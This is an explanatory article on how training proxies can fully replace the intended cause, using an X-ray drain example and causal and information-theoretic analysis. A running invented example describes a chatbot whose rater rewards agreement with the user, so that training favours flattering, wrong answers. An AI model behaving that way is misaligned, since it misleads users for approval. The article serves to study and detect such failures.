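# Proxies that screen off the intended cause during training, and how to detect them before deployment

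## What does it mean for a proxy to screen off the intended cause?

In supervised learning, developers collect inputs, such as X-ray images or written answers, attach a label to each (a diagnosis, a rating, a reward), and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. They usually intend the output to depend on one feature of the input. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs should respond to the lung. But the training procedure only compares outputs with labels, so the model can match them just as well using any other feature of the image that correlates closely enough with the labels.

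A proxy "screens off" the intended feature from the label, to use an old term from the philosophy of science, when it predicts the training labels so completely that the intended feature adds no information. The data then give no reason to prefer a model that uses the intended feature. This is an extreme case of the problem researchers call "shortcut learning" or "spurious correlation", terms they often use for features that match the label most of the time.

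### Three variables and a definition

The intended cause, C, is the feature the developers want the model's output to depend on, such as a collapsed lung or the correctness of an answer. The proxy, S, is another observable variable that is correlated with the label in training, such as a medical device visible in the image, or an answer's agreement with the user's opinion. The label, Y, is the training signal. In the simplest case, each variable is either 1 or 0, so there are eight possible combinations, and the training distribution gives the probability of each. Real data sets usually contain images and labels but rarely record C or S, which stand for what a careful observer could read off each image.

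Write P(Y=1 | S=1) for the probability that the label is 1 among examples where the proxy is present. The proxy screens off the intended cause from the label when

P(Y=y | C=c, S=s) = P(Y=y | S=s)

for every combination of c and s that occurs in the data. In words: once S is known, C tells nothing more about Y. Statisticians call this conditional independence of Y and C given S.

Screening off can also be defined using information theory. Entropy, H(Y), measures uncertainty about the label in bits. An evenly split yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label known for certain has 0. The mutual information I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that C removes. The conditional mutual information I(Y;C|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|C,S) is the uncertainty that C removes when S is already known. S screens off C when I(Y;C|S) = 0.

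The term "screen off" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* was published posthumously in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for one of his examples, in which the two leading actors of a theatre troupe eat together. One meal in ten is bad. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after a bad meal and 0.1 otherwise, so both are ill on 7.3 per cent of nights, compared with the 2.9 per cent expected if their illnesses were unrelated. After a bad meal, both fall ill 64 per cent of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8. Once we know whether the meal was bad, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

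There the real cause does the screening, but a variable that merely accompanies the cause can do it too. Wesley Salmon's *Probabilistic Causality* gives an example from Ellis Crasnow. On some mornings Brown finds the coffee already made at the office and a visitor waiting, and on exactly those mornings Brown has taken the 7.30 bus instead of the 8.30. The bus ride satisfies Reichenbach's formulas for a common cause of the coffee and the visitor, but it caused neither. Brown's secretary had made an appointment the day before, and the early bus is another effect of that appointment, perfectly correlated with it. Salmon used the example as an objection to Reichenbach's theory of causation. It also illustrates the hazard in training models, since a variable that always accompanies the cause can stand in for it in every statistic.

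### No separating cases: the chest drain

Suppose we have 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 of which show a collapsed lung. The labels are accurate, so Y=1 exactly when C=1. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out trapped air around the lung and is visible on the X-ray. In one version of the collection, X-rays of collapsed lungs usually show a drain, while in the other, every X-ray of a collapsed lung shows one and no other X-ray does.

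| Lung | Drain | Label | Images (drain usual) | Images (drain always) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Yes | 1 | 400 | 500 |
| Collapsed | No | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Sound | Yes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sound | No | 0 | 490 | 500 |

If a drain usually but not always accompanies a collapsed lung, a model that reported a collapse whenever a drain was visible would match the label on 890 of the 1,000 images. It would fail on the 100 collapsed lungs without a drain and the 10 sound lungs with one. These 110 images are separating cases, in which the proxy and the intended cause give different answers. The drain provides I(Y;S) = 0.54 bits of information about the label and the lung provides the other 0.46 bits, so the drain is a strong proxy but does not screen off the lung.

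When the drain always accompanies a collapsed lung, the two middle rows are empty. The lung and the drain then each provide the full bit of information about the label, so I(Y;C) = 1 and I(Y;S) = 1. Because the drain alone determines the label, the lung adds no further information, and I(Y;C|S) = 0. The equation in the definition holds here because the images with a drain include no sound lungs to compare with the collapsed ones.

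### Separating cases with the wrong labels: the rater

The other invented example is a chatbot trained on human approval. C is now the correctness of an answer, S is its agreement with what the user already believes, and Y is a rater's approval. Users are right more often than not, so correct answers agree with them more often than wrong answers do: P(S=1 | C=1) = 0.8 and P(S=1 | C=0) = 0.4. The rater looks only at agreement, approving agreeable answers with probability 0.9 and disagreeable ones with probability 0.2. (These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real raters.) With 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, the expected counts are as follows.

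| Answer | Agrees with user | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 400 | 360 | 0.9 |
| Correct | No | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Yes | 200 | 180 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | No | 300 | 60 | 0.2 |

The rater approves correct answers at a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and wrong ones at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, which would reassure a developer who checked only whether the rater prefers correct answers. But agreement accounts for the entire 28-point gap. Among agreeable answers, the rater approves correct and wrong ones at the same rate, and the same is true among disagreeable answers, so I(Y;C|S) = 0, as with the drain that is always present.

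Yet 300 of the 1,000 answers are separating cases, of which 100 are correct but contradict the user and 200 are wrong but agree. The inputs therefore include the cases needed to tell correctness from agreement. The rater caused the problem by approving 20 per cent of these correct answers and 90 per cent of these wrong ones.

| Bits of information about the label | X-rays, drain usual | X-rays, drain always | Rated answers |
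|---|---|---|---|
| In C alone | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| In S alone | 0.54 | 1 | 0.39 |
| In C once S is known | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| In S once C is known | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Separating cases per 1,000 | 110 | 0 | 300 |

So I(Y;C|S) = 0 can describe two quite different failures that need different repairs. With the drain always present, a model that relies on the lung and a model that relies on the drain both match all 1,000 labels. Ten times as many images from the same source would leave the same two rows empty, but accurately labeled X-rays taken before treatment would distinguish the two models.

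Training on the rater's verdicts favours the proxy outright. A model that tracked agreement would match the rater on 860 of the 1,000 answers, while one that tracked correctness would match on only 640 (380 correct answers approved and 260 wrong ones rejected). More data of the same kind would only make the estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 more precise. The labels have to change, which means someone must judge the cases that separate correctness from agreement by a method that checks correctness.

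The difference also affects how a developer can look for separating cases. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding proxies in text classifiers, starts from training examples that contain a surface cue but have a label that contradicts it. It then checks whether the model predicts the cue's usual label more often on these examples than on texts without the cue. In the X-ray collection where the drain is usual but not always present, that group is the 10 sound lungs with drains. Where the drain is always present, the group is empty and the check cannot run. In the rated answers, the group is the 60 agreeable answers that the rater rejected. Of these, 40 are correct and 20 are wrong, the same two-to-one ratio as among agreeable answers in general, so the rejections provide no information about correctness. To find separating cases in data like these, a developer needs to know C from a source other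 than the label.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph makes the difference between the drain and the rater easier to see. It has one node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another where the first is a direct cause of the second. For the X-rays the graph is S ← C → Y: the collapse leads doctors to insert the drain, and the collapse leads the radiologist to write "positive". For the rated answers it is C → S → Y: correctness makes agreement more likely, and agreement brings approval. (Strictly, correctness and agreement both depend on what the user believes, but the simpler graph gives the same result.)

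The Markov condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains at length, links causal graphs to probabilities. According to this condition, a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything that is not one of its effects. In C → S → Y, agreement (S) is the only direct cause of approval (Y), so it screens off correctness (C) from approval. This holds whatever the rater's approval rates, as long as correctness doesn't also affect approval directly.

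Nothing of the kind follows from S ← C → Y. There the lung is the direct cause of the label, and the Markov condition entails only that the lung screens off the drain. When the drain also screens off the lung, that is an accident of exact matching, and one untreated patient would undo it. (Causal discovery usually assumes such accidents away; the name of the assumption is faithfulness.)

Inferring the graph from the statistics is harder. If agreement screens off correctness and there are no other independences, C → S → Y, C ← S ← Y and C ← S → Y all fit the data. An earlier account of Salmon's, which tried to capture causes through statistical relevance alone, had the same problem. In its standard example, a fall in air pressure causes both a drop in the barometer and a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that the pattern of relevance would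 be the same if the barometer caused the pressure and the pressure caused the storm.

An intervention can distinguish such worlds. The notation do(S=s) means setting the proxy to a chosen value from outside while leaving the intended cause as it is, which corresponds to deleting every arrow into S in the graph. A storm is more likely when the barometer is low, which concerns P(storm | barometer low), but drawing mercury out of the barometer by hand does not make a storm more likely, which concerns P(storm | do(barometer low)). In a review of Salmon's work, Cosma Shalizi remarks that Salmon's formulas do not mark this difference, although Salmon understood it and appealed to experimental manipulation in explaining screening off.

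The operation distinguishes the two invented examples, which conditional independence could not do. In the X-ray collection where the drain is always present, P(Y=1 | S=1) = 1. If someone gave every patient a drain before the X-ray and an accurate radiologist labelled the results, half the lungs would still be healthy, so P(Y=1 | do(S=1)) = 0.5. The drain predicts the label without affecting it. With the rater, P(Y=1 | do(S=1)) = 0.9, the same as P(Y=1 | S=1). Rewriting a wrong and disagreeable answer to flatter the user's view, while keeping the error, raises its chance of approval from 0.2 to 0.9.

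### How screening arises

Several ordinary ways of gathering data can make a proxy screen off the intended cause. In the graphs below, D is the source of an example and E is the design of a training environment.

| Route | Graph | Invented example | Separating cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from separate sources | C ← D → S, C → Y | Every collapsed lung comes from a hospital whose scanner prints a mark in the corner, every sound lung from one whose scanner does not | Missing |
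| Proxy is a consequence of the cause | S ← C → Y | Doctors drain every collapsed lung before the X-ray | Missing |
| Labeller sees only the proxy | C → S → Y | A rater who cannot check facts rewards agreement | Present, but their labels follow the proxy |
| Environment in which the two always coincide | C ← E → S, C → Y | The exit of every training maze is in the top right corner | Missing |
| Proxy is made from the label | C → Y → S | A radiologist writes a note on the image after the diagnosis | Missing if the labels are accurate |

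Merging sources is probably the easiest of these to do by accident, because each hospital's images may be perfectly good. The problem appears only when one hospital supplies the positives and the other the negatives, and taking both kinds from both hospitals removes it. The problem with treatment is harder to remove, because doctors will continue to drain collapsed lungs, and the images that would help, taken between the collapse and the drain, may be scarce in the archive. A diagnostic model would also be most useful on those images, since a patient with a drain in place already has a diagnosis.

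The maze differs in that its designers control everything. Let C be whether a step takes the agent nearer the exit, and S whether it takes the agent nearer the top right corner. In an open maze with the exit fixed in that corner, the same steps do both, so rewarding the agent for reaching the exit also rewards it for reaching the corner. Placing the exit at random is easy, but someone first has to notice that its position could vary.

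*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes three mechanisms that can associate a label Y with a proxy S in text classification. The label can generate the proxy (Y → S), an unobserved common cause can produce both (Y ← U → S), or selection can create the association (Y → K ← S, where K records whether an example got into the data). In the selection case, K is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Even if Y and S are unrelated in the world at large, they become dependent among the examples that were kept, because keeping an example depended on both. For example, if a collector of film reviews keeps only those that are both rude and negative or both polite and positive, tone will predict verdict perfectly in the resulting file.

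Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately made all three of their mechanisms fall short of full screening. For label-generated proxies, they inserted tokens into the texts that agreed with the label 70 per cent of the time in one training set and 90 per cent in the other. They were testing invariant risk minimisation, a training method that discards features whose relation to the label varies between data sets. The method needs some variation, and there would be none if the tokens agreed with the label 100 per cent of the time in both sets.

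Their set-up also shows that either failure can occur by the same route. They applied 20 per cent label noise before inserting the tokens. If the tokens always matched the noisy labels, every text with a changed label would be a separating case in which the label matched the token and not the text. With accurate labels and tokens that always matched them, there would be no separating cases.

### Full screening and partial correlation

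Much published work concerns proxies that overlap with the intended cause without replacing it, and its definitions do not always cover full screening. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, require that the proxy carry information about the label that the intended cause lacks in training, and that it carry none in deployment. The training condition is I(Y;S|C) > 0, the fourth row in the table of bits above. The rated answers satisfy it, with 0.33 bits. Neither X-ray collection does, because the labels are accurate and the drain adds nothing once the lung is known. By this definition the drain would not count as a problem even when it is always there. The definition tests whether S adds information about the label once C is known, whereas screening off means that C adds none once S is known. When both features predict the label equally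 well, a model can still learn the wrong one, even though doing so does not improve its accuracy.

A proxy that only partly overlaps with the intended cause can also make a model unreliable. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem, then stretched the problems' numerical values in a way that leaves both algorithms' behaviour unchanged. The model's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both sets of problems. Unlike full screening by exact matching, partial overlap leaves some evidence in the training data about what each feature contributes.

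In the *Spawrious* benchmark (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), which contains generated images of four dog breeds against chosen backgrounds, the dog's appearance adds a small but nonzero amount of information about the breed once the background is known. In one training set, 97 per cent of each breed's images have a background that no other breed shares, and the remaining 3 per cent have a background common to all four. An unshared background identifies the breed, so the dog's appearance adds information only when the background is the common one. In those images all four breeds are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the dog's appearance always reveals its breed, I(Y;C|S) = 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 bits. For a companion training set with proportions of 87 and 13 per cent, the figure is 0.26 bits.

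The same benchmark includes sets in which groups of breeds and groups of backgrounds have a correlation of exactly 1. In the easiest set, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt or in jungle, and labradors and corgis only on snow or beaches. Background therefore fully screens off the dog when predicting which pair it belongs to, but it doesn't determine the breed within the pair as long as the developer has both halves of the training data. In either half alone, each breed has a single background and each background a single breed, so background fully screens off the dog for all four breeds.

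Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, prove that the change from partial to full screening off is sudden. They study models that predict a sound from a video. The intended cause C is the event, such as a cup hitting the floor, the proxy S is the appearance of the objects, and the label is the sound. Suppose each event has its own appearance throughout training, so that S = π(C) for some one-to-one function π. Let μ(C) be the best prediction of the sound from the event. (The full version also includes the scene, which matters little here.) A model can then infer the event from the appearance and predict the sound with μ(π⁻¹(S)). On every training example π⁻¹(S) equals C, so the two predictions have the same error, and minimising training error cannot select one over the other. If any share of the examples breaks the match, however small, the appearance-based model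 has a higher error than the event-based one.

In a simulation with eight kinds of event, Xu and colleagues raised the probability that appearance matched event in the training data, then tested an ordinary model on data where the two were unrelated. Its squared error was 0.0013 when the probability was 0.5, 0.0026 at 0.95, and 0.1816 at 1.00. On data like the training data, the error stayed near 0.001 throughout. This is strong evidence of a threshold in a clean simulation. However, the proof concerns the lowest error attainable with unlimited data, and does not guarantee that a large network trained on photographs will make good use of a few cases where appearance and event differ.

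The threshold also makes full screening in the strict sense rare, because it allows no exceptions. Some patients are X-rayed before the surgeon inserts a drain, and some keep the drain for a day after the lung has recovered. Either kind of patient adds cases to a row that would otherwise be empty. Raters make exceptions too. If the hypothetical rater looked up one answer in twenty and judged those on correctness alone, the approval rate for agreeable answers would be 0.905 when they were correct and 0.855 when they were wrong, so a gap of zero would become five points. Full screening occurs in simulators, benchmarks built for the purpose, and datasets whose positives and negatives came from different sources.

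A proxy can appear to screen off the intended cause fully in a sample when it does not in the population. If 3 in every 1,000 patients were separating cases, about one in twenty random samples of 1,000 X-rays would contain none. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, more than a third of such samples would contain none. A hospital network that then used the model on 100,000 patients would see about 300 separating cases at the higher rate and 100 at the lower.

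## Why does good test accuracy not reveal the problem?

A held-out test scores a model on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a proxy that accompanies the intended cause in both the training and the held-out examples.

### Why the two predictors score the same

Let S be an exact copy of C in the training distribution, as in the X-ray collection where the drain is always present. Let f_C be a predictor that uses the lung, and let f_S apply the same rule to the drain. Both give the same output on every training example, so they have the same average loss, or training risk. Held-out examples come from the same distribution, where S differs from C with probability zero, so the two predictors also get exactly the same held-out score, whatever the loss function, the size of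 the test or the amount of noise in the labels. For squared error, this is the first part of Proposition 1 in the work by Xu and colleagues on predicting sounds from videos.

The second part gives the cost once the two come apart. Suppose S and C now vary independently, each with its old frequencies, and the label still depends only on C. Write μ(C) for the average label given C. The expected squared error of any predictor f that reads C and S splits into two parts:

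E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − μ(C))²] + E[Var(Y | C)]

The second part is noise in the label, which no choice of f can reduce. The first part is zero for f_C, which outputs μ(C). But f_S outputs μ(C′), where C′ is the value of C that the proxy suggests, and C′ is now an independent draw. Its excess error is

E[(μ(C′) − μ(C))²] = 2 Var(μ(C)).

A predictor that ignored the image and always gave the average label would have an excess of only Var(μ(C)), so after decoupling, relying on the proxy is worse than using no information. For the X-rays, μ is 0 or 1 equally often, so its variance is 0.25, and f_S mislabels half the lungs.

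Deployment rarely separates the proxy from the intended cause so completely. If the labels are accurate, the error rate of f_S in use equals the share of separating cases, where the proxy and the cause disagree. In an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, f_S would classify every lung as healthy and so miss every collapsed one.

### Full and nearly full coupling

The proof covers only exact copies, so Xu and colleagues varied the coupling in their simulation of eight events and eight appearances to see what happens when the copying is nearly exact. The appearance copies the event with probability ρ and is otherwise chosen at random from the eight, which still gives a match one time in eight. The event and appearance therefore differ in 7/8 × (1 − ρ) of the data, or about 4.4 per cent at ρ = 0.95.

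Each "video" is a list of 32 numbers that mixes the event, the appearance and some noise. Each "sound" is a list of 16 numbers that depends on the event and the distance to its source. Xu and colleagues trained a small network for 3,000 steps on batches of 256, then evaluated it on 4,000 new samples, both with appearance still coupled to the event and with the two independent.

While the decoupled error rose seventyfold between ρ = 0.95 and ρ = 1.00, the error with the coupling intact went from 0.0011 to 0.0010, so the score a developer would normally see improved slightly. Scaling the network from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters at full coupling did not reduce the decoupled error (0.173 for the smallest, 0.184 for the largest). The simulation favours the proxy because its designers made the event signal only 0.6 times as strong as the appearance signal. The proposition does not imply which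 of the two features a network will use.

The length of training also matters, in opposite directions on the two sides of the threshold.

| Coupling ρ | Separating cases | Decoupled error, 400 steps | 1,500 steps | 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0010 |
| 0.95 | 4.4% | 0.0099 | 0.0028 | 0.0012 |
| 0.99 | 0.9% | 0.0519 | 0.0216 | 0.0015 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.1046 | 0.1131 | 0.1320 |

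(The errors at full coupling are lower here than in the main sweep, so the figures are best compared within the table.)

At ρ = 0.99, a batch contains about two separating cases. The network eventually learns from them to use the event, but after 400 steps its decoupled error is still half of what full coupling produces. Fewer than one held-out example in a hundred is a separating case, so by a rough calculation this failure would add only about 0.0005 to the average held-out error. If training stops early, a held-out test can therefore miss a proxy that is not an exact copy. At ρ = 1.00, there are no separating cases, and longer training makes the decoupled error worse.

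A dataset can also have many separating cases overall but none for some classes. In another run, four of the eight events always had their own appearance and the other four had random ones. Nearly 44 per cent of the examples were separating cases, all in the second group. The median decoupled error was 0.0488 for the first group and 0.0012 for the second. Developers should therefore count separating cases for each class.

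Forcing the model to keep as little information about its input as possible does not remove the proxy, for the reason given in Proposition 2. Eight equally likely events take 3 bits to record, and so do their eight appearances if the two match one-to-one. A code that stores only the appearance is then as short as one that stores only the event, and predicts the training sounds equally well. In the simulation, a network that had to pass everything through six numbers had a decoupled error of 0.1637, only slightly better than the unrestricted network's 0.1816.

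### Training methods that need separating cases

The usual remedies for spurious correlation adjust how training uses the examples. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard form of reweighting, which sorts examples into groups by label and proxy and multiplies each example's loss by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the data. In the X-ray collection where drains are usual, each of the 10 sound lungs with a drain gets a weight of 100, and each of the 490 without one gets about 2. In the collection where the drain is always present, there are only two groups, each with half the images and a weight of 2, so reweighting only doubles the loss.

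Group-robust training, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, has the same problem because both f_C and f_S are perfect on the two groups that exist.

A network can still learn the proxy when a few training examples separate it from the intended cause. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on reweighted examples to recognise blond hair in photographs where hair colour correlated with gender. The smallest network had a 25.6 per cent test error in its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training example exceeded 60 per cent. Their explanation is that a large network can use the proxy for most examples and memorise the exceptions.

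With the rater who approves agreeable answers, all four combinations of agreement and approval occur, so reweighting can make approval and rejection equally common among agreeable answers, and equally common among disagreeable ones. Since correctness affected approval only through agreement, the weighted approval rate is then one half for every kind of answer. The result is useless because neither agreement (the proxy) nor correctness (the intended cause) now predicts approval.

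Missing combinations are sometimes recoverable. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that each feature contributes its own separate term to the log-probability of an image. With three of the four combinations of lung and drain, one can then work out the fourth:

collapsed, no drain = collapsed, drain − sound, drain + sound, no drain

The collection where the drain is always present supplies only two combinations. In both, the lung term and the drain term occur together, so no weighted sum separates them. Mahajan and colleagues prove that their limit on extrapolation is sharp. Under their assumption, a hospital would therefore need only some X-rays of recovered patients whose drains were still in, not X-rays of untreated collapses. But the assumption is doubtful here, because a drain lets the lung re-expand, which changes what a collapse looks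 like.

Invariance methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, need the proxy's relation to the label to vary between environments, meaning data sets gathered under different conditions. If every hospital drains every collapsed lung before the X-ray, that relation does not vary, and these methods cannot tell the drain from the collapsed lung. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, no amount of data identifies the invariant features if the proxy's relation to the label is identical in every environment. Adding one hospital with a different practice might therefore help far more than adding many with the same practice.

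Their experiment with coloured digits suggests that most of the gain came from more varied data. Invariant risk minimisation scored 61 per cent on the worst group when the environments shared one relation between colour and label, and 84 per cent when the relations differed strongly. Ordinary training improved almost as much, from 54 to 76 per cent.

Developers also need to know which example came from which environment. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, A and B, that match the label 75 and 85 per cent of the time in pooled data. These data could arise in two ways. In the first, A is the cause, and B copies the label 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. In the second, B is the cause, and A copies the label 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 70 per cent in the other. The pooled data are the same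 in both cases, even though neither feature screens off the other. A method that guesses the environments can therefore succeed only by assuming something about which feature is the proxy. One such method scored 67 per cent on digits when shape was the cause and 18 per cent when colour was.

Domain adaptation adds unlabelled examples from the target, the setting where the model will be used. Its classical method, importance weighting, multiplies each training example's loss by how much more common that kind of example is in the target. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), this requires the two settings to share statistical support, meaning that the same kinds of examples can occur in both. The training set contains no untreated collapsed lungs, so importance weighting has no examples of them to weight.

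Other methods transform the images until training and target data look alike. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) warns that many transformations can align the data without aligning the classes. Suppose drains and collapsed lungs are as common in the target data as in training, but now occur independently. A transformation that keeps only the information about the drain would make the two datasets match, and so would one that keeps only the information about the lung. The unlabelled target images would still include some that show a drain or a collapsed lung but not both, and an expert could label a few of them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem showing that, in some problems, no amount of labelled training data makes up for having no sample from the target.

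### How many separating cases a clean sample allows

Suppose a developer has checked n examples for both C and S and found no case that separates them. If such cases occur at rate q, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial.

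For n = 10,000 the bound is 0.03 per cent, or at most about 300 separating cases in a million deployed uses, though the true number may be zero. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean examples. The bound also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the population the model will serve. Ten X-rays of one patient therefore do not count as ten examples, and a clean sample from one hospital gives no bound on the rate at another.

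Test accuracy reveals little even when the test set contains cases that separate the proxy from the intended cause. If such cases make up 0.03 per cent of examples, a held-out test of 2,000 would contain 0.6 of them on average. A model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still average 99.97 per cent accuracy.

The mismatch in scale is larger for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. This method needs test queries with at least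 a small chance of causing a failure. A model that relies on a perfect proxy may never fail on queries where the proxy and the intended cause agree, which would leave no trend to extrapolate.

### When the held-out labels repeat the error

If the rater who labeled the training answers also labels the held-out answers, the model that tracks the rater's agreement outscores the intended model on the test, as it did in training. A developer who picks the model with the higher score therefore picks the wrong one.

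A short formula covers this and the earlier case. Let q be the share of separating cases in the test, and r the fraction of those whose label follows the proxy. The two models give the same answer everywhere else, so

accuracy of f_S − accuracy of f_C = q(2r − 1).

For the rater, q = 0.3 and r = 260/300, so the gap is 22 points. When the drain is always present, q = 0 and the gap is zero. The model that tracks the intended cause scores higher only if there are separating cases and more than half of them have the right label.

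The formula assumes that f_C recovers C perfectly. Real models don't, so a proxy can raise the held-out score even when the labels are accurate, by adding information where the model is uncertain about C. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a related trade-off in a network that detects tumours in tissue slides. As they retrained its last layer for longer, accuracy on slides like the training slides tended to rise while accuracy on slides from elsewhere fell. They found similar patterns in four of five further datasets. Choosing models by held-out score would have missed the ones that were most accurate on data from elsewhere.

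Mistaken labels are common enough to matter. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models, and the corrected labels less often, which suggests that the errors were systematic enough to learn. Correcting the labels did not change the overall rankings of models at the error rates found, but on ImageNet a smaller network would have overtaken a larger one if the prevalence of mislabelled images had risen by 6 per cent.

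In recent language model benchmarks, errors are much more common among the questions that models fail. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts attributed 148 of 152 audited cases from three public-source benchmarks to errors in the benchmark or the grader, and four to the model. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the problems in an audit of coding problems that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Both audits show that correct answers were marked wrong, but neither shows that these errors follow a proxy that a model could learn.

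*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags a question when stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones, which suggests that the label is wrong. Of the flagged questions, 81 per cent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. One reward model (a model that predicts which output people would rate higher) agreed with the wrong labels 78 per cent of the time, while its peers did so 38 per cent of the time. It may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. In either case, agreeing with the wrong labels raised its score.

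The method works because most strong models' predictions differ from the bad labels. If all of them had learned from raters with the same preference for agreement, the strongest would match the biased labels best, and the method would not flag those labels.

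## Which of the two will the trained model use?

When the proxy is an exact copy of the intended cause, a model can fit the training data equally well using either, so which one it uses depends on how it learns. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Many sets of weights would fit the labels, but gradient descent tends to find ones it can reach quickly, and these usually rely on the feature that is larger, simpler or easier to extract from the input.

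### Two features that always agree

Suppose a linear model reads only two numbers from each X-ray, one for the drain and one for the lung. Let S be +1 for an image with a drain and −1 for one without, and let C be +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a sound one. A drain is a bright tube, while a collapse may show only as a thin dark rim, so let the drain have scale a and the lung a smaller scale b. The model's output is

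f = w_S·aS + w_C·bC,

and a positive output means "collapsed".

If L is the loss on one example, its slope is L′(f)·aS with respect to w_S and L′(f)·bC with respect to w_C. In the collection where the drain is always present, S = C in every image, so the two slopes are always in the ratio a to b. Both weights start at zero, so after any number of steps they are w_S = ka and w_C = kb, for the same k. The output multiplies each weight by its feature's scale a second time, which gives

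f = k(a²S + b²C).

With a = 3 and b = 1, this is k(9S + C), and the drain accounts for 90 per cent of the output. The output is 10k for a collapsed lung with a drain and −8k for one without, so the model classifies the collapsed lung without a drain as sound, with 80 per cent of its usual strength.

The learning rate, the length of training, the loss function and random errors in the labels affect k but not the 9-to-1 ratio. Gradient descent also finds the smallest weights that fit. To produce an output of 1, it uses weights of 0.3 and 0.1, while a model that relied on the lung alone would need a weight of 1.

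A few separating cases would eventually correct this model, but slowly. Suppose the drain and the lung disagree in 1 per cent of images, equally often in either direction, and the labels follow the lung. The weights that minimise squared error then put all the weight on the lung feature. But gradient descent learns the combined response to the two features about 280 times faster than it learns how to divide that response between them. The two rates are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, 9.96 and 0.036. Something similar probably explains why the networks that Xu and colleagues trained with 0.9 per cent separating cases still relied heavily on the proxy after 400 steps.

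Larger networks are not linear, but they behave almost linearly early in training. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that each feature's contribution in a two-layer network at first grows with its squared size times its correlation with the label. For the collection where drains are usual, that correlation is (400 − 10)/1,000 = 0.39 for the drain and 500/1,000 = 0.5 for the lung. With the same scales of 3 and 1, the drain's contribution starts out growing seven times as fast as the lung's, only slightly less than the nine times it would be without the 110 separating cases.

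### Simplicity bias

Simplicity can matter as much as size. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with it. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four. When they gave networks one simple feature and 249 banded ones, each sufficient to predict every label, the networks used only the simple one.

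They found the same with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. After training four standard image networks, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. Replacing the photograph had no effect, but replacing the digit reduced accuracy to chance. The photographs were not too hard to learn, since one of the four networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone.

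In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95 per cent of the labels, while the banded features could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95 per cent on held-out data. Without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100 per cent. Combining several independently trained networks did not fix the problem, because each had learned the same feature.

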